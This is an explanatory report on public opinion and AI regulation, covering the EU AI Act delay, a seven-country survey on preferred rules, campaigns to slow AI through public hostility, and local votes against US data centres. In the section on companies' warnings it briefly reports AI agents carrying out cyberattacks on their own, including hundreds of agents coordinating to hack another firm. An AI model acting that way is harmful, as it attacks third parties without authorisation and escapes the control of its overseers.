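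It is easier to explain why voters did not prevent the delay. Most Germans had never heard of the rules, and few people would notice a postponed assessment of recruitment software, but the companies knew what compliance would cost them. The new law's one outright ban concerns fake sexual images, perhaps because anyone can understand that harm, its victims are identifiable, and politicians had more to lose by ignoring it.

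### Whether heavy rules prevent trust from growing

Some critics think the delay did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act is excessive, especially in its demands on high-risk systems, and that the delay has only given the EU more time. The industry's complaints about cost also lead to an argument that reverses the Commission's reasoning. If people come to trust AI by using it, rules that keep products off the market also prevent trust from growing.

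*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people more familiar with AI tend to trust it more, and most people who had tried a robotaxi thought better of driverless cars afterwards. But a small company that makes diagnostic software might well give up because of the Act's paperwork, and patients would then never find out how good the software was.

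But Danes' use of generative AI nearly doubled without any rise in the trust index, and Americans became gloomier about AI as they used it more. The argument also fits poorly with the delayed rules, which apply to systems that employers, banks and police forces use on other people. Being screened by hiring software, for example, doesn't make a job applicant familiar with it. Most people gain their experience of AI from chatbots, which the high-risk rules mostly don't cover.

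The Commission replies that the rules are still coming. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) also stresses that the amendments keep the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. If so, the Commission's claim about trust can first be properly tested after December 2027. Pollsters could do this by asking people in the EU and in countries without such a law how much they trust hiring and credit software, both now and once the rules apply.

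## An experiment in seven countries on which rules people want

The EU's AI Act puts safety first, relies on public authorities for enforcement and applies across a group of countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested whether people want rules like that. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States.

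Respondents first rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree", the average was 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Such ratings give little information about which rules people want, so most of the survey was an experiment in which respondents had to choose.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, and ask which option they prefer. From many such choices, they can estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents saw pairs like this one.

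| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Someone who wants both safety and international rules has to choose the one that matters more to them. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

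The main result is a *marginal mean* for each feature, the share of times people chose a proposal with that feature, averaged over its other features. People chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would score 50%. Safety scored about 56% and innovation about 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Government authorities beat technology firms by only 2.9 points, and international rules beat national ones by the same margin.

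Marginal means understate how people choose when a feature is really at stake. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, and in those pairs a safety proposal could only win half the time. If *p* is the percentage who chose safety when it competed directly with innovation, then:

0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *p* = 56.25

This gives *p* = 61, so people preferred safety by about 61% to 39%. The same calculation gives nearly even splits on the other two questions, with people preferring government over firms and international over national rules by roughly 52.5% to 47.5%.

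Many of these preferences were also weak. People chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, an effect almost as large as that of safety. Because the order was random, this effect cancels out in the averages. But the preference for government grew by three to four points after the first of the three subject areas, which implies that people had almost no preference between government and firms when they started. The preference for safety did not depend on the order.

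### China, the United States and the other five

The table shows each country's gap in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks gaps that could be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
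| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, were the only ones where respondents didn't prefer international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no preference. This matters because an international agreement on the most advanced AI would achieve little without both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's position in the competition over AI.

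An American survey gives some support to this explanation. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. If both groups are large, their preferences could cancel out and produce the American gap of nearly zero.

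The preference for government over firms was strongest in China, but this result is hard to interpret. People in a closed autocracy may be reluctant to tell a survey company that they would rather have someone other than the government in charge.

The claim that people in all seven countries prefer safety is well supported for only five of them, because the preference in China and India was too weak to rule out chance. The preference also seems to hold across much of Europe. YouGov found in 2025 that majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries, including Poland and Romania, thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development.

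Some answers also depended on what the AI would do. People preferred international rules most strongly (by 5 points) for AI in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and firms.

Across the seven countries, the most popular combination was safety, government and international rules, which people chose 59% of the time. The least popular was innovation, firms and national rules, at 41%. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the first to the EU's approach and the second to current American policy. Americans chose the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, so they least liked the combination that resembles their own government's policy.

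People with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a much weaker preference for safety than people with none of these, by 8.5 points. Most legislators and senior officials belong to the first group. This may help explain why policy differs from what the public wants, although the experiment did not study officials.

### Does distrust create the demand for rules?

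A well-known economic theory holds that people want regulation because they don't trust each other or the companies they deal with. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that governments regulate more in countries where people trust less. In its model, distrust creates demand for regulation, and regulation then discourages trust from forming. A country can therefore settle into either high trust with few rules or low trust with many. The model also implies that people in low-trust countries will want the state to intervene more even though they know its officials are corrupt.

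If this were true of AI, people who distrust technology firms should be the most supportive of rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no sign that they are. Their statistical model estimated how people's characteristics and attitudes related to agreement that AI requires regulation, as shown below.

| Compared with | Group | Difference in support (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| People who see AI as an opportunity | People who see AI as a risk | +0.63 |
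| People who missed at least one of three factual questions on AI | People who got all three right | +0.26 |
| People with low trust in technology firms | People with high trust in them | +0.13 (not significant) |
| People with low trust in government | People with high trust in it | +0.12 (not significant) |

The two differences for trust are small enough to be due to chance, and they are in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. In a second version of the model, which only separated people who agreed from everyone else, the link with trust in firms was statistically significant and still positive.

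This doesn't quite refute the theory. The model compares people who see the same amount of risk in AI, but those who distrust technology firms tend to see more risk. If distrust makes AI seem dangerous, and that makes people want rules, the whole effect would appear in the model as an effect of perceived risk. The question was also so general that a satisfied ChatGPT user could easily agree with it.

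*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier survey, from 2023, that asked 1,099 American adults about much harsher measures, including slowing AI development and banning AI smarter than humans. When the researchers left perceived risk out of their model, an increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI companies went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down. When they included perceived risk, the fall shrank to 0.14, and the link between trust in companies and support for bans disappeared. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing and banning AI.

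Distrust of companies may therefore have more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want rules at all. This is only a plausible reading, because the two surveys differ in year, wording and countries, and neither can show causation.

Bullock and colleagues also found that people with more trust in government were more willing to slow AI down, which is the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues would predict. But most of their measure of trust was about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who think a rule would work have more reason to want it.

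These results suggest that AI companies could win back the public's trust and still face demands for regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who love AI, 57% wanted more. Legislators may still not act on this support unless the public is hostile to AI.

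Political views seem to affect support for AI regulation less than one might expect. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation, and Navigator Research found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored more regulation. In the German survey of 2023, however, Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended on which party people intended to vote for. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income, ownership and welfare, which may miss differences between parties on technology.

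### Wanting rules and doubting every rule-maker

Trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules. In the seven countries, people with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government over firms. This preference was weaker among people with high trust in technology companies, but even they slightly preferred government.

Confidence in the possible rule-makers is low in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, while 59% doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and found that two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, also found support for governing AI alongside low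 to middling trust in those who would do it.

People can want a rule while having little confidence in the regulator that enforces it, because they are comparing the rule with having no rule. Suppose a woman thinks that recruitment software, left alone, would wrongly reject 20 of every 100 applicants, and that a weak regulator would prevent a quarter of these mistakes. She has little confidence in the regulator, but she still wants it, because 15 wrong rejections are better than 20. She would change her mind only if she expected the regulator to do harm of its own, for example by protecting big companies from new competitors.

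Many Americans also seem to judge "the government" by who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden during that period. A Democrat may want AI laws that last for decades but not trust the current administration to write them.

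When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, came second at 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. The experts had a clear lead, but more than half of respondents left them out even with three choices.

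Independent experts also have no power to fine a company or take its product off the market. A regulator that people would trust probably needs the government's legal powers and the experts' distance from politics. Its members could serve fixed terms that outlast a president and refuse money from the companies they inspect. It could also ask critics of the industry to check its findings, then publish their comments. Pennsylvania's governor similarly consulted critics of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident.

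The survey by Sargent and colleagues gives another reason for caution. When asked how important it was for someone to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents answered 6 or more out of 10, and almost half gave the maximum. But when asked whom they would trust to run such systems, they most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion. It could equally mean that people had considered the options and distrusted them all.

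Among those who did choose, more than half preferred a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. That question was about operating AI rather than regulating it, and the pleasant sound of the word "partnership" may have increased support. The low score for AI companies in the Navigator poll suggests that a regulator run jointly with them would be less popular than the idea of a partnership.

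The appeal of "independent experts" may also fade once specific people are appointed and have to make unpopular decisions. An AI regulator that does its job badly will lose public confidence, as the government did after Three Mile Island, even if its founders carefully separate it from politics.

### Hypothetical rules and real priorities

None of the proposals in the seven-country experiment mentioned drawbacks such as more expensive products, a delayed medical tool or foreign inspectors in a country's laboratories. Lundgren and Tallberg used invented proposals to vary one feature at a time without people thinking of a particular law. That makes the comparison between features more reliable, but a real bill would also face opponents and advertising, and its support could fall quickly.

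The samples came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. People with little education were hard to reach, so the researchers gave extra weight to those they found, in some cases more than 16 times the weight of an average respondent. This makes the Indian and South African figures especially uncertain. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the results were much the same without them.

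The experiment also did not measure how important AI is to people compared with other issues. People who chose safety in all nine pairs may never think about AI when they vote. The Navigator poll offers a rough measure for the United States. The share of Americans who named AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. AI is now level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A member of Congress who votes against AI rules therefore still has less to fear from voters than one whom they blame for high prices.

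## The argument that public hostility can slow unsafe AI

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks, such as AI helping terrorists kill thousands or escaping human control, argue that public hostility could slow dangerous development even if Congress never passes a strict law. When advocates made this argument in 2025, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's regular survey. The advocates concluded that Americans already disliked AI enough but did not give the issue enough priority.

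They advised talking more about job losses, surveillance and decisions made by algorithms, which most people find easier to picture than extinction. They expected hostility to create many small obstacles. It would encourage insiders and journalists to speak out, push companies into making promises that others could hold them to, and give local and state officials a reason to obstruct the industry.

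### Whether hostility makes insiders speak

Whistleblowers act out of duty and a belief that they will make a difference, and advocates of this argument think a sympathetic public strengthens both motives. These advocates compare AI companies to the American monopolies of around 1900. Journalists knew that angry readers would buy exposés of the monopolies. The exposés made readers angrier, which made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to act against the monopolies.

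Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said that he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models a fairly low risk. Within days, three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

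In this case the insider influenced the public more than the reverse. The pollster David Shor found that AI's salience rose as much in one week after the resignation as in the whole previous year. Earlier resignations don't follow the polls either. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly complained that it neglected safety, in a year when Americans viewed AI fairly favourably.

Advocates' own example suggests another explanation. They credit the AI safety community with giving Leopold Aschenbrenner the confidence to leave OpenAI and speak out, though by his own account OpenAI fired him. The respect of a few thousand like-minded people probably matters more to a researcher than a national poll. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the events of September as a "preference cascade", in which people who privately share a view start to voice it once others do. He also notes in *The AI Preference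 Cascade Reaches Farther* that former employees speak more freely than current ones, whom the companies discourage from discussing the risks. Public hostility doesn't remove that pressure, but it may explain why so many people read Coxon's posts and why senators responded so quickly.

### Whether companies keep promises made under pressure

Advocates accept that companies often make promises only to look good, but they think activists, investors and regulators can still use those promises to put pressure on them. They point to the oil industry, where BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" around 2000 and ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018 after pressure from investors.

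BP's later record is discouraging. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, but nobody had the power to hold it to that target. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, when investors wanted higher profits.

AI executives' public statements have roughly followed public opinion. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for AI regulation in a Senate hearing in 2023 and told senators in May 2025 that there was no need for it, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). Americans became less negative about AI between those hearings. By September 2026 their opinion had worsened again, and Altman was warning that AI could go "very badly".

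But other things had changed. Donald Trump, who opposed most AI regulation, became president again in 2025. The warnings of September 2026 followed Coxon's resignation and companies' disclosures that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on their own, according to Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*. In one attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack another AI firm. OpenAI also cited safety concerns when it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The cyberattacks are enough to explain the pause without public hostility, though a company would be unlikely to name its unpopularity as the reason.

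Companies' spending is better evidence of what they want than their statements. In February 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI companies were spending heavily on politics, mostly to prevent regulation that might slow them down. Two months later, OpenAI published a policy paper that suggested higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun took this as a sign that the political mood had shifted. She may well be right, but OpenAI can't raise taxes itself, so the proposal costs it nothing until legislators take it up.

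### Stopping things and starting them

Advocates also claim that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, and that this favours caution. For example, Trump failed to repeal Barack Obama's health care law in his first term, and years of protest helped defeat the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 proposed changes between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Ordinary citizens' views had almost no effect once the researchers accounted for those of affluent people and organised interests.

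Political inertia works against anyone who wants new limits on AI, because companies may already train powerful models without a permit, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop them. Inertia helps opponents when a company needs permission, as it does for a data centre, and when the industry itself wants to change the law, for example through federal preemption of state rules.

Advocates answer that obstruction can work even if every individual measure fails. They argue that if AI is unpopular, any state attorney general or senator in a marginal seat might campaign against it, and companies will spend more on safety, or at least on public relations, to avoid giving them a reason to. Politicians do seem to respond to public hostility. Axios found Democratic governors who had championed AI "in fast retreat" by February 2026, and governors of both parties said that voters feared its effects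 on children and jobs.

It is less clear that companies respond to public hostility by making AI safer, since they can also hire lobbyists or build in another state. San Francisco banned city authorities from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. Advocates count these bans as successes for local opinion, but companies went on developing the technology and selling it elsewhere.

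### Badly aimed rules and the lead over China

An angry public may get rules that do little for safety. *Artificial Debates* argues that some political force will probably organise the backlash around the message "ban it", which is easier to communicate than a plan for careful regulation. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire expects a hasty reaction to a crisis if Congress keeps putting off serious policy, which could produce rules that fail to protect Americans and also damage the country's competitiveness.

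McGuire thinks Americans' dislike of AI is a strategic risk because it is the technology that matters most to their economy and armed forces. He wants the United States to extend its lead over China, which he argues would leave room for regulation at home. He would let the government test advanced models before release, limit its use of AI for surveillance, share the economic gains more widely and keep American chips out of China.

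The argument depends on whether slowing American AI would make the world safer. Slowing American companies delays the danger for everyone if they are well ahead. But if Chinese companies are close behind, they could build the same dangerous systems a little later, with less American influence over how they do it. Hostility in the United States also has little direct effect on China, where respondents in the seven-country experiment showed almost no preference for safety over innovation.

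McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He reasons that AI's capabilities are doubling about every four months, which means roughly eight doublings, or a 250-fold increase, by polling day. But voters react to lost jobs and higher bills, which may not grow nearly as fast.

Brookings, another think tank, is more optimistic about what backlash can achieve. It describes a "common reform cycle" in which advocates promote a technology, problems accumulate, the public demands action and policymakers respond, as happened with cars and television. That cycle can take decades. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Congress first required national safety standards for cars in 1966. Brookings also expects distrust to slow AI adoption, but Americans' use of AI has kept rising.

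### Dividing the public

AI could also become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States, with one party opposing safety rules because the other supports them. Brookings found in 2025 that concern about technology crossed party lines. Since then Democrats have become more negative than Republicans, but each party is also divided. Axios contrasts Bernie Sanders with Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who is more favourable to AI, and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon with Trump. These divisions make a clean split between the parties less likely for now.

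Some critics fear that crude attacks on AI, especially AI art, push enthusiasts towards "accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Their evidence was a Reddit forum of about 13,000 accelerationists. A more general forum on advanced AI had 3.7 million members at the time, so the effect was probably small. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that people find it easier to believe what their friends will approve of, which is a reason to expect some backfiring.

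### Whether worries about jobs and water carry over

A more serious objection is that the harms people care about most may have little to do with catastrophe. Residents who reject a data centre because it would use too much water have no reason to object if the company builds it in another state, and a model trained there is just as dangerous. Some of AI's fiercest opponents think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is a marketing story, so they are unlikely to campaign for limits on it.

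Shor found in September 2026 that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Getting people to act on that concern is harder. In a trial with 3,467 British adults, the Social Change Lab, a research group, gave participants material on different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and human extinction scored 14. Yet American attention rose sharply that September after Coxon warned about extinction. Perhaps the messenger mattered more than the subject, since he had given up his job to deliver the warning.

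In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. So the two worries don't seem to compete for attention. But advocates of using public hostility to slow unsafe AI have so far mostly assumed that one worry leads to the other, which the experiments don't show.

Institutions created in response to one harm may be more likely to extend to other risks than public opinion is. Britain's campaign for online safety gained much of its force from the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed large amounts of self-harm content on social media. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covered much more than self-harm content, giving the regulator Ofcom powers over fraud, terrorism and other illegal content. An agency set up to deal with AI's effects on children could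 similarly begin testing advanced models, if its founding law is broad enough.

Stirring up public hostility to slow AI can also be dishonest. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticises organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. This criticism has some force even for people who share the fear. A campaigner who stokes worries about AI's water use in order to slow superintelligence asks for trust while hiding her reasons. If the public finds out, it may also doubt her next warning about superintelligence.

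### How long attention lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem before most people do. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first is confident of a solution. As people learn what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and stop being exciting to watch.

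AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since many Americans find chatbots useful and few seem to have lost a job to AI so far. It doesn't meet the third, because new models and accidents keep it in the news. Attention may therefore come in waves, each of which could fade as fast as the reaction to Three Mile Island did.

Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes created when public interest is at its height usually outlast that interest. The rules that followed Three Mile Island and the European laws on GM food both did. This is a problem for a strategy that relies on making companies nervous, because laws still apply after voters lose interest, but a company that only fears officials can relax.

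### Threats and violence

Hostility to AI has already led to violence. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

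Prosecutors allege that four days later Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's offices. He had travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say he was having a mental health crisis. According to Sun, two other people shot at Altman's door within days, but their motive is unclear.

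Moreno-Gama had written about existential risk and had once used an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another organisation critical of AI, condemned the attack. The two April attacks seem to involve different grievances, one about a local building and the other about human survival, so campaigners can't avoid the danger by choosing the milder subject.

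Threats have reached ordinary employees too. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describe a man who got into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and said that a top executive was going to be killed. Another man allegedly threatened the children of the company's staff. Besides harming the people threatened, such threats undermine the strategy of using public hostility to slow unsafe AI, because they may make researchers more reluctant to appear in public, including those who might otherwise speak out about unsafe practices.

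In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, McCabe (2026) counts the shooting at Gibson's home and the firebombing as terrorism but finds no coordinated campaign. Nobody died in either attack. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that credible threats make up only a fraction of the online content opposing data centres.

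McCabe thinks the danger would grow if opponents decided that peaceful methods could not work. In South Africa, members of the African National Congress turned to sabotage in 1961, after police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. Americans have far more ways to object, but many trust neither party to handle AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack on Altman may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety into political action. Anyone who tries to make the public more hostile should therefore also offer people a lawful and effective way to act, such as supporting a bill.

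### Predictions for the American cases

Events in the United States in 2025 and 2026 offer a chance to test these claims. Advocates and critics expect different results.

| Subject | If hostility slows unsafe AI | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that communities reject | Companies train their models later or with less computing power | Companies build elsewhere and keep to schedule |
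| Industry attempts to block state rules | Legislators abandon them for fear of voters | They succeed once attention moves on |
| New AI laws | They come to cover the most advanced models | They cover only bills, jobs and children, or legislators write them in haste after a crisis |
| Party politics | Both parties compete to look strict | One party adopts the cause and the other resists it |
| Attention after a scare | It stays high enough to worry officials | It fades within months |

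If a company or government slows AI down only after a cyberattack, and had shown no sign of doing so while public opinion was worsening, the attack is a more likely cause than public hostility. The evidence for hostility as the cause would be stronger if officials acted first in the places where voters were angriest, or if politicians who had resisted limits on AI changed their position after it lost them votes.

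## Local opposition to data centres in the United States

Americans in many towns can vote against the data centres that run AI, and in 2026 they often did. This makes data centres a good test of whether local opposition slows AI down.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had warned of this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "We will quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy," he said, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). He meant that people would stop tolerating AI's use of scarce electricity unless it improved health, education, public services and business. This idea of "social permission" is close to what others call social licence. Nadella assumed that people would judge data centres by what AI achieves, but most residents have judged them by their effects on the town.

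### From a few disputes to fifty votes

Two disputes that later became well known date back to 2024. Late that year, an investment firm bought a vacant office complex in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, and a data centre proposed for the site led to a fight. The city of Sunbury, Ohio, announced a large Amazon project that November.

Some communities opposed new data centres after living near existing ones. Jerome Township in Ohio already had two Amazon sites when its trustees banned new data centres for nine months in September 2025, affecting up to four projects. Residents had complained of an "industrial buzz", the public radio station WVXU reported in *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025). One trustee said that the noise might be within the legal limit but that people still could not tolerate it.

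Voters became directly involved in April 2026, when Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, described the vote as the first of its kind. At that point, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a running list kept by the nonpartisan election reference site Ballotpedia, had only five local measures for the whole year. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. By early November, Ballotpedia's total for the year was 50, including three votes due in December.

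*No Byte Tonight* (Kiser, 2026) reports that in August the city council of Fredericksburg, Virginia, voted 7–0 against rezoning land for two data centre buildings, giving up a projected $23.4 million in tax revenue. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch, cited in Thornton (2026), *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities*. "Disrupted" is a broad term, so the total may include projects that later found another site as well as those that were cancelled.

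Polls in 2026 found that most Americans would oppose a data centre in their area. In a Gallup poll conducted in March and published in May, seven in ten said they would oppose a local AI data centre. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found 75% opposed in August. In the CBS exit poll in November, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers could be focus of Massachusetts ballot question in 2028*. These three polls surveyed different groups of people, so they don't prove that opposition rose over the year. But Quinnipiac asked the same question twice and found that opposition rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. That is more than the 56% who opposed a local nuclear plant shortly before the Three Mile Island accident.

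### What residents object to

Electricity prices are the leading concern in most accounts. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes people who were already cutting their spending and feared what they would have to give up next if bills kept rising. Officials reply that data centres are only part of the cause. The City of Sunbury's *Data Center Development in Sunbury, Ohio* (2026), a question-and-answer document for residents, attributes rising prices to overall growth in demand and the cost of maintaining and expanding the grid, but accepts that data centres add to that demand.

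The two sides disagree most about water. An Amazon official told Ohio legislators that one of its data centres "uses less water than a few car washes do annually", according to Inside Climate News. Yet Amazon's negotiated agreement with Wilmington, Ohio, would reserve 613,500 gallons a day for its campus there, nearly all of it for cooling, or about 224 million gallons a year if Amazon used it all. The reservation is a maximum, and a campus is larger than a single data centre, but residents have good reason to ask which figure applies to them.

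Many residents think their towns get too little in return for hosting data centres. Amazon promised Sunbury at least 50 full-time jobs for a $2 billion investment. Some towns, such as Trenton, Ohio, offered more visible benefits. Trenton told residents that data centres would pay for a year without the city's general property tax, millions of dollars for schools and a 30% discount on YMCA membership. Four in five voters there still backed a ban on large data centres.

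Other objections are about how data centres would change the surrounding area. Joe Kruger, who keeps bees on a 40-acre farm near Trenton, learned that an 18-building Amazon campus might surround his land. "Total shock. I had no idea," he told the Cincinnati television station WCPO (*Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*).

Residents object partly because data centre plans take them by surprise. Some Ohio officials signed nondisclosure agreements with developers, so they could not tell residents who wanted to build or what they planned. In Piqua, city commissioners approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta through an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. One voter said it felt as if it was "done sneakily", according to WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). In November, at least 70% of voters chose to remove each of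 three commissioners, including the mayor, and 67% voted to ban large data centres. The officials' conduct may have angered people as much as the data centre itself. Secrecy also denies residents the evidence they need to judge whether a council deserves their trust, which makes its later promises about noise or water less credible.

### Sunbury and Amazon

Sunbury is a city of fewer than 9,000 people near Columbus. In May 2024, after two public hearings and five meetings, its council rezoned land in a planned business park for light industry, a category that permits data centres. Residents learned that Amazon would build a $2 billion campus there when the city announced it in November 2024, six months after the formal chance to object to the zoning had passed.

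The city had competed with sites in Indiana, Virginia and Minnesota, and offered Amazon an exemption from 87.5% of property tax for 15 years and 75% for another 15. When residents asked in early 2026 whether they could stop the project, the city answered that Amazon already had a right to build. The council would mainly check that the plans followed the rules.

Opposition still grew, and on 15 April 2026 the city council of Sunbury, Ohio, unanimously banned new data centres until 31 January 2027 to study their effects on health and safety. At the meeting, a resident who works in data centres said that Amazon would bring in its own staff. Another suspected that the pause was "a management strategy", according to WOSU's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). Her suspicion had some basis, because a nine-month pause would have little effect on Amazon's plans. The company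 did not intend to start the first building until January 2028, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS plans $2bn data center campus in Sunbury, Ohio*.

Residents then collected enough signatures for an amendment to the city charter, and the Ohio constitution obliged the council to put it on the ballot, according to 1808Delaware (2026), a local news site. The amendment prohibits data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Amazon sent its head of public policy to answer questions on local television in October. On 3 November about 79% of voters supported the ban, and Amazon said it was "disappointed with the result".

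In mid-November it was still uncertain whether the Sunbury vote had blocked Amazon's project, although campaigners and some news outlets reported that it had. The city manager said that lawyers were working out what the ban meant for Amazon, according to The Columbus Focal's *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo* (2026). The answer depends on whether Amazon has vested rights, the legal protection that lets a developer finish a project under the rules in force when it began. Ohio courts have not settled when a developer acquires these rights for a project of this size.

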